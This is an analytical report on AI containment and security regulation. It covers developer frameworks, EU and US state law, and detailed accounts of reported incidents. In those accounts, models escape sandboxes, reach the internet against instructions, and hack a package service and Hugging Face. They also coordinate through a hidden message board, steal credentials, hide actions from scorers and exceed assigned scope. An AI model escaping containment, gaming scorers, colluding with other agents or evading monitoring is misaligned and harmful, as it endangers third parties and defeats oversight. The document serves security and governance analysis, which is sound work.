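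| xAI (2025) | None specific to security | A motivated non-state actor | Protection against theft; no list of controls | Not specified | Not specified |

### Commitments, aims and what rivals do

Like these documents, OpenAI's later publications mix promises with hopes. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this an "aspirational north star". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published that October, it urges governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control, a recommendation that does not bind OpenAI itself.

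Under its commitments, OpenAI may also lower its requirements in an area where it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning is sound for misuse by customers, because OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. It makes much less sense for a research cluster. If a model breaks out of OpenAI's network and attacks a hospital, a competitor's earlier carelessness does not reduce the harm. OpenAI did not limit the exception to misuse, although a strict reader could argue that the condition about overall risk rules it out for a research cluster.

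Google DeepMind ties its security less closely to what rivals do. According to ConductAtlas, the company acknowledges that its measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. This is true of protecting weights from theft, since a thief can target the least protected company. Anthropic made a similar argument for declining to commit to SL4 on its own. But a company benefits from containing its own agents whatever its competitors do, so the argument doesn't justify waiting for them to act first.

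### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that all the leading models exceed.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, and xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. METR's template for safety frameworks (2025) quotes the Code's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This standard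 is high, but a regulator would have trouble proving that a company had fallen short of it.

The security chapter is more concrete and requires each company to state which attackers its security should stop. These must include outsiders not working for a state, as well as insiders. The company has to include states only if it expects them to attack. It must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

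The Code also treats the model as a possible insider threat. It calls for protection against models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or commit sabotage, and its suggested measures include sandboxes. This is probably why OpenAI put its sentence about sandboxes and egress under the heading "Insider threats", next to staff screening.

It is less clear whether these duties cover models used only inside a company. The Code's signatories promise to protect a model throughout its life, until they publish or securely delete the weights. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that a model it never sells falls outside the Act, even if that model is its most dangerous. If a model later goes on sale, regulators have a good case, based on the Code's wording, that the duty began during training.

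The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out, and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The deadlines run from when the company learns of the model's involvement. Reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

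### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.

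However, SB 53 sets no minimum security standard. Each company writes its own, and the state can punish it for breaking that standard, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. OpenAI's statement that model execution is sandboxed "with restricted egress by default" could have legal force because it appears in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has designated as its framework under SB 53. Any dispute would be about whether the document's limited coverage of internal models extended to the machine in question.

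The reporting rules leave out much of what a security team would call an incident. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that counts even without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

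A model could leave its sandbox during a cyber evaluation and read another company's files, using only a flaw it had found and hurting nobody. The developer would then have good grounds for saying that SB 53 didn't require a report. Under the EU Code, the same event could start a five-day reporting deadline if the model was within the Act's scope.

California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't create an agency to inspect research clusters. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

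New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It imposes no duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have to publish and follow a framework like California's, including its provisions on weights and internal use. They will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To the extent that New York has borrowed California's definition of an incident, the shorter deadline will not apply to a breakout that injures nobody.

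### OpenAI's Critical cyber category, clause by clause

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had become its first model to meet the Critical threshold, its highest cyber category. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no chapter on research clusters, so its requirements for a cluster that trains and tests such a model have to be put together from several clauses.

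OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In describing the resulting danger, OpenAI mentions hacking of military systems, industrial systems "or OpenAI infrastructure", so its own threat model includes an attack by the model on the network where it runs.

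OpenAI says models that have reached "or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level need extra safety and security controls during development, whether or not it plans to release them. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, work on the safeguards must start without waiting for a formal decision. The cluster should therefore have these controls in place before the evaluation that determines whether the model is Critical.

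The strictest clause requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this clause would allow work to resume as soon as the standard was written down. But another clause requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, so the cluster also has to meet the standard in practice.

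The framework doesn't contain the Critical standard, but its minimum can be worked out, since a Critical model can hardly need less protection than a High one. The cluster must at least have the practices that OpenAI requires for High models:

- separate network segments and isolated workloads
- access limited to what each person or system needs, with regular reviews
- vetting of outside software, which would include whatever a package service fetches
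- continuous monitoring, with staff on call to respond
- adversarial testing and independent audits.

None of these strictly forbids connecting the model to the internet. For instance, a cluster could have separate segments that can each still reach outside addresses.

A Critical standard must also protect against the model itself, because OpenAI says its approach at this level has to withstand misalignment as well as malicious people. Going by the examples in the appendix, a developer could limit the model's internet access, credentials and ability to save its state, log its actions where nobody can edit them, and have another AI monitor it. People would need to act on the monitor's warnings before significant harm occurred. The appendix also includes "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to get past simpler versions of the real controls. If it fails, there is some reason to trust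 the real ones. Because these are only examples, OpenAI could leave one out without breaking its promise, but it would still need other controls that gave the same protection. On a cluster with a Critical cyber model, it is hard to see what could replace a strict limit on internet access.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for models at the High level only in large-scale internal deployment. A short cyber evaluation is arguably not a deployment, so a High model could undergo one without those safeguards. At the Critical level, this gap disappears because the safeguards are required throughout development. This is a large difference given how uncertain the boundary between the two levels is, and OpenAI itself treats any single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

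OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leaders can act without the group and accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. No outside body has to agree. The exception for careless competitors applies in principle even at the Critical level.

OpenAI's conduct shows how it reads the halt clause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had defined stronger requirements and started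 to implement them. Some Astra training and evaluations met them, but a significant number of workloads were still paused.

This reading is defensible if the requirements of 7 August already amounted to a Critical standard, in which case only work that did not meet it had to stop. If they did not, the text required OpenAI to halt all further development of Astra once it accepted that the model was Critical, and arguably as soon as it forecast that the model would be. OpenAI has described several of the controls but has not said whether it had approved a complete Critical standard by that date, so the answer for 7 August is "not disclosed".

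OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was in progress, and in late September, after the Astra announcement, OpenAI was still working on a framework to set out its new practices for training. On 18 November it described some of these practices in an account of its safeguards, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarised. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls fit the Critical threat model much better than the 2025 list for High models does.

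An outsider would struggle to enforce the halt clause. The Frontier Governance Framework, the document OpenAI must follow under California law, defines its top cyber tier in almost the same words as the Critical threshold. It says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not include the promise to halt development.

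## What developers had said about models breaking out before July 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed "OpenAI infrastructure" among the targets that a Critical model might hack. OpenAI later reported that in July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, its models broke into the company's internal research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had named the danger in only a few words, while Anthropic had been writing about it at much greater length since October 2025.

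### Sabotage from inside the company

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report as practice, in case its Responsible Scaling Policy came to require such assessments.

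Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four catastrophic risks, including sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It described eight ways this could happen. In one, called self-exfiltration, the model copies weights to an outside server and runs there. In another, called a rogue internal deployment, the model runs an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers. Anthropic again rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

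By then, Anthropic considered its own models potential intruders, but its safeguards were mostly designed for models doing work for employees. In a companion report on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, Anthropic listed automated monitoring of how staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, along with checks on proposed code changes, general security monitoring and protection for the model weights.

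OpenAI described a similar system in March. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it covered coding agents in "standard internal deployments". After each session ended, an AI model read the agent's reasoning and actions and sent suspicious cases to people for review, so the system could uncover misconduct but not stop it in progress.

### The Mythos Preview containment test

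On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release largely because the model was skilled at attacking computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a test in which an early version got out of a restricted environment.

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a sandbox computer meant to reach only a few approved online services. A second AI model, playing a user, told Mythos Preview to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. Mythos Preview escaped, gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher.

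It then posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic called this a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success". The escape showed what the model could do when told to, but posting the details was its own decision, and a bad one, because they could have shown strangers a way through Anthropic's defences.

Anthropic said the test did not show the model "fully escaping containment". The sandbox computer was separate from the machines that ran the model and held its weights, and the model did not show that it could reach those weights or any internal service. This is reassuring about theft of the weights, but not about attacks on other organisations, which need only an internet connection.

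During training, the model got past network restrictions without being told to. Anthropic used an automated system to review several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that the model had occasionally reached the internet and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut through its task. The model tried to get past the restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. In every case Anthropic saw, it used the connection only to complete its task.

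Anthropic also counted "a few dozen significant incidents" while its own staff were using the model. Early versions obtained credentials that the company had deliberately kept from them. One version published an employee's internal material by mistake. Another was asked to stop a single evaluation and shut down every similar evaluation anyone at the company was running.

Anthropic was fairly confident that in these cases the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It considered the final version greatly improved, though not completely free of the tendency. It admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff on 24 February. Before doing so, it had held the model back for 24 hours of alignment tests, which it had never done with an earlier model. In those tests, the model refused to steal weights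 or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The worst behaviour emerged only later, in ordinary use. The hold also applied only to employees' use of the model as an agent, and the model had already been running code in training.

### The safeguards Anthropic relied on in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic separately assessed whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether the controls would fail, because a model can cause harm only if both happen.

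Anthropic's confidence came more from Mythos Preview's behaviour than from its own controls. For self-exfiltration, it rated both its monitoring and its security around the weights as "weak" mitigating factors. It relied more on the model's apparent lack of inclination to escape and on the limited damage it thought an escaped copy could do. It gave similar ratings for rogue internal deployments. For the most autonomous work inside the company, Anthropic used either sandboxes or software that blocks risky actions, but it thought the model could probably get past at least one of them.

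The main control was a monitoring system in which Claude Opus 4.6 read most of the work that agents did for staff, and researchers reviewed about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. In one exercise, Anthropic mixed five simulated attacks into a day's traffic, and the later filtering stage passed four of them on to researchers. Two real incidents, in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, triggered the first stage but never reached a researcher. The system reviewed actions after they happened, which Anthropic acknowledged made it "an unsuitable mitigation" for irreversible actions.

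Anthropic wrote in the update that this monitoring "does not cover reinforcement learning and most evaluations". Training had a separate monitoring system, which Anthropic said might miss rare incidents. Anthropic kept logs of all training episodes and most evaluations, so it could investigate later if it had a reason to.

In the other passage, Anthropic wrote that configuration errors in its training and evaluation sandboxes could sometimes let a model with Mythos Preview's skills escape. Anthropic was using the model to look for weaknesses in these sandboxes, so it expected the model to be "somewhat likely to fail" to break out. That is weak assurance for environments where a model makes a very large number of attempts.

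Before the release, outside testers found that Mythos Preview was highly capable of escaping sandboxes through known flaws and wrong settings, but it found no new flaw in a properly configured, fully updated one. This gave some reason to think that careful configuration would be enough to contain the model. However, the result was a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since its performance was still improving when the tests reached their length limit. Anthropic had also reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, so there was little reason to assume that sandbox software would be an exception.

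Anthropic's April update also excluded "honest mistakes", whereas its February report had included "innocent mistakes" made in high-stakes situations. The April threat model might therefore not cover a model that attacked a real company believing it was a practice target. None of the six pathways involved a model attacking another organisation from inside a test, though Anthropic said they were only representative.

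### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, its own account of an internal model that had got out of a sandbox. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods, and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry about two months earlier. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff monitored access to it. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

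One failure happened in an internal evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it in record-setting entries.

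In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked it after detecting a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. The model described this openly in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI said that each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

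OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

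On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access "several weeks ago". The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The two statements are compatible if the first refers only to staff use of the long-running model, because the break-in happened during an evaluation. But anyone relying on the first statement would have greatly overestimated how well OpenAI was containing its models.

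### What the developers had foreseen

The developers were unprepared in July, perhaps because they understood the danger but were slow to build the controls. Or they may have recognised the danger in the coding agents that their staff used, but not in the systems where they trained and tested models.

Anthropic's record fits the first explanation well. On 7 April it wrote that its training and evaluation sandboxes might let a model escape and that its main monitoring did not cover most evaluations. It could have searched its cyber evaluation transcripts then for signs that Claude had reached the internet, but it began only on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems.

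Besides the security effort described earlier, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month from April, and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. Much of this work was about cheating. In the system card, Anthropic had likewise classed the model's unauthorised internet access during training as "a form of reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. That description is accurate, but it presents the problem as one of bad task design, when it was also a failure of network security.

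OpenAI's post appeared only a day before it disclosed the break-in. But access had been back for several weeks by 20 July, which suggests that OpenAI had known since June or earlier that a model could find a flaw in an evaluation sandbox and use it to reach the internet. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings, following tests in which models proved able to escape their environments, that the way it trained them risked a "breakaway hacking incident". This report is second-hand, and OpenAI's own post is better evidence.

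The second explanation is therefore wrong about what the companies knew but accurate about where they put their controls. Anthropic's main monitoring covered the agents that employees used, and its 24-hour hold delayed only that kind of use. OpenAI's new monitor alerts the user of a session, which helps little in an automated evaluation that nobody is watching. The safeguards in OpenAI's framework against misaligned High models applied only to large-scale internal deployment.

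OpenAI had controls meant to keep models off the internet during evaluations. It described its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that restrict what code a model can run. But blocking the internet also stops a model from looking up test answers, so these controls do not prove that OpenAI expected a model to attack them.

Neither company seems to have planned for a model attacking an outside organisation during a test. The evaluations in which Claude reached real systems ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic and its customers, but not the organisations that Claude reached. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the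 incidents in cyber evaluations. If its April estimate had fully allowed for such incidents, Anthropic would have had much less reason to raise it.

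## How OpenAI's models got out of their test environment

In the two months before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly got around the controls on its research systems. According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents found a way to communicate with one another, then reached the internet, and then took over the service that supplied their software. OpenAI rebuilt that service in early July, but agents were back on the internet within two days.

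### The environment before the incident

OpenAI trained and evaluated models in what it called a container-as-a-service environment. A container gives a program its own files and processes, but usually shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. Each run had its own container, with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled network access separately, and the rules varied by task. Some tasks had no internet access, while others could get web content through WebCache, a service that applied central rules to what it fetched.

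The containers installed software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own systems. The containers had no direct internet connection, but Artifactory did. Many training and evaluation jobs logged in to it with the same credential, which in practice let agents store files there as well as download packages.

OpenAI says it designed these controls to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and connections to prohibited destinations, and to let it see what each model did on the network. It does not list stopping an agent from attacking the package service, or stopping agents in different runs from working together, among their purposes, although it meant most agents to be isolated from one another. The shared credential also made it harder to tell which agent had done what. The security engineer Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an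 AI Story* that Artifactory could not distinguish between jobs that logged in as the same user.

OpenAI had thought carefully about the sandboxes themselves. According to The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued in a public talk on 1 July for microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own operating system core. He warned that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and take full control of a machine. But OpenAI did not require microVMs for every job in this environment until 20 July, so some jobs had probably been running without them.

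### The first escapes, in May and June

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the files through Artifactory. The block on internet access held, but the agent left a file on Artifactory.

Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began to write their own, using Artifactory as a message board. The separation between runs had failed. All the containers had access to the same storage and a credential to write to it, so the agents didn't have to break out of a container or exploit a flaw. Giving each run its own storage area, or making the packages read-only, would have prevented this.

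By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to make it send requests to the internet for them, helped in part by information from the message board. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed some of this activity around that time. The containers still had no direct connection to the internet, but Artifactory could reach far more than the few sites that supply software, which was a failure of egress control. Restricting Artifactory to a strict list of permitted destinations would have made the flaw much less useful.

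Agents in an unrelated research job also misused WebCache on 26 May. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's platform. The agents were using a route to the internet that OpenAI had given them, but the egress control failed to stop them from writing to another company's platform with other people's credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July attack.

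On 26 June, the agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, the service OpenAI was relying on to keep them off the internet. They were taking part in ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation that tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. A shared credential gave every agent that held it a starting point, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials to get past the limits on an ordinary user. By 29 June, agents were running their own commands on the service.

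OpenAI staff investigated an alert on 27 June but let the evaluation continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable, and the investigation that followed uncovered the break-in.

### The rebuild and the second escape

OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. OpenAI also stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory that it knew about and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. These measures seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

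However, agents could still reach Artifactory, which could still reach the internet. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents opened a public bug-tracking page. They had found another route through Artifactory, which OpenAI attributes to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

The message board returned the same day, with the agents now putting their messages in folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. METR understood that Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating.

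OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an agent created these folders without logging in, which may point to a misconfiguration. According to JFrog's notes, as reported by ToolsLib (2026), anonymous access to Artifactory is off by default and customers should leave it off. OpenAI may have turned it on so that jobs could still install packages without the shared credential. A flaw could also have let the requests through, and OpenAI has not explained what happened.

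On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and later that night a second agent did the same. OpenAI does not say how either agent did this. The second agent then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. This is the incident's best example of defence in depth, because a separate barrier stopped the direct connection after the sandbox had failed. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which those controls did not cover.

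Some of the protections in the rebuilt Artifactory also held for a few days. Agents obtained anonymous access tokens on 9 July but failed to turn them into administrator rights. They succeeded on 13 July using another unknown flaw, and stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials, which let them forge administrator credentials at will.

From 9 July, agents also worked on replacing a trusted piece of test software in Artifactory's store with their own version, again using an unknown flaw. They succeeded, so any job that fetched this software could have run an agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any job did.

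### The compromise of Hugging Face

Once on the internet, the agents relied heavily on other people's security mistakes. They took over a Modal cloud customer's application, which needed no password, and used it to relay their traffic. They stored data on another service, in an account whose credentials had leaked. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. All 14 could be used to upload data.

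The servers that run Hugging Face's live service automatically process the datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July, a dataset prepared by an agent caused one of these servers to disclose credentials. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access on several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. OpenAI says these attacks used zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities) in Hugging Face's software. The agents also found credentials on the servers they had broken into, which made it much easier to get further into Hugging Face's systems.

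Agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They used stolen credentials to join Hugging Face's private network and get past the protection around its source code. On 13 July, they altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached the released software. One agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a server's credentials and tried to use them to gain wider access, but Hugging Face's permissions stopped it. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and that the daily totals add up to 17,613 actions.

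Parts of the attack were fast, but more than three days passed after the agents regained internet access before they first stole Hugging Face credentials. After OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, WeLiveSecurity (2026) rejected the idea that the attack had happened too quickly for anyone to stop. A single working limit on where Artifactory could connect might have prevented the attack at any time during those days.

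An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained this model, which was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had planned to isolate each run, which would have limited what any one agent could achieve, but the board made a credential that one agent found immediately available to hundreds of others.

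### Access to OpenAI's own cluster

The evaluations continued after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. On 19 July, agents noticed that the machine running their container had a recently disclosed flaw in its operating system, Linux. They found a published exploit and adapted it to take full control of the machine. The separation between container and machine had failed, as had OpenAI's process for installing security updates.

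The same day, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model from the same family as Astra, regained administrator rights over Artifactory. Other agents had left the material needed to forge credentials in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the environment could read. Horatau blames the clean-up after the first compromise for not removing this material. But OpenAI's timeline dates the theft of the signing key to 13 July, a week after the clean-up, so it is more likely that OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft and the key still worked.

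The agents then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, although OpenAI does not make clear which run was responsible. They obtained tokens for the company's systems for storing secrets, managing cloud identities and permissions, and automatically building and testing software. They used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the research environment to internet traffic.

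The control that failed at this stage was least privilege, the rule that each system should have only the access it needs. Taking over a test environment should not have exposed hundreds of secrets, least of all those of the tool meant to detect the intrusion. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and that the whole incident did not affect customer data or its products.

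### What OpenAI says about model weights

The technical report does not say whether the agents could have reached any model weights or tried to. It mentions weights only when describing OpenAI's response. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known jobs using models in the internal model's family and locked down the weights, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys.

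OpenAI names a few of the 956 secrets but does not say whether any of them gave access to places where it stored model weights, or how far those places were from the cluster that the agents controlled. Anthropic did address this when it reported Mythos Preview's escape.

OpenAI's description of the environment before the incident also doesn't mention a limit on how much data could leave. The largest single transfer OpenAI reports is a 731-megabyte file that an agent downloaded through Artifactory. A terabyte of weights would be nearly 1,400 times as large. No public evidence suggests that agents copied weights out, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what would have stopped them.

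### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

Each task in ExploitGym gives an agent some flawed software to attack. The agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

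METR reports that some tasks were impossible because no one could exploit the specified flaw in the way the task required. The benchmark's designers had not intended this, and it can be hard to tell in advance which tasks are impossible. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, to measure the most they could do. This gave those with impossible tasks plenty of opportunity to look for weaknesses around them. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board.

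Training had made this worse. OpenAI had rewarded models for results they obtained in unintended ways. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it exploited a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward. Attempts to probe the environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. That model had also been trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet, so it probably learned what it did in July partly from the containment failures of May and June.

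OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test solutions, and its technical report still describes their aim as finding solutions online. METR, however, found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

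METR's account is more convincing for the period it covers, mainly 7 to 13 July. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, although it relied heavily on AI agents to read them and warned that these AI readers were often unreliable. OpenAI also agreed in its August blog post that many agents already had the correct flag before they attacked Hugging Face.

The agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, which put OpenAI's records of their behaviour at risk. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says it saw attempts to falsify records of agents' actions, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records. Investigators should not rely solely on a transcript that the agent may have been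 able to influence.

Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and refused to take part. Others had doubts but carried on after another agent gave them permission. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that OpenAI had removed more protection than the test required, because a developer can switch off refusals and still tell the model which systems are off limits.

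### Unknown flaws or a design error

OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated this sandbox", but that agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package service to get around its restrictions. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* gives a similar account of how the models escaped. On this view, OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions, and the models got past them with attacks nobody could have known about.

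Security engineers were much less sympathetic. Horatau called it "just bad design" to give every agent access to a shared component with its own internet connection. He noted that web browsers have long used sandboxes on the assumption that an attacker will eventually break one. *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports the similar view that most security professionals expect software to have flaws and that the real problem was including the package service at all. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) called the incident "a major security failure" that OpenAI had turned into a public relations opportunity.

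The following table lists the main steps on OpenAI's side and shows which of them depended on an unknown flaw.

| Date | What the agents gained | Control that failed | Unknown flaw needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | A message board | Separation between runs | No |
| 26 May | Internet access through Artifactory | Egress control | A flaw, but OpenAI does not say whether it was already known |
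| 26 May | The ability to write to Hugging Face through WebCache | Egress control | None disclosed; agents used exposed credentials |
| 26 June | Administrator rights over Artifactory | Limits on user rights | Yes |
| 8 July | Internet access again | Egress control | Yes |
| 8 July | A new message board | Separation between runs | No |
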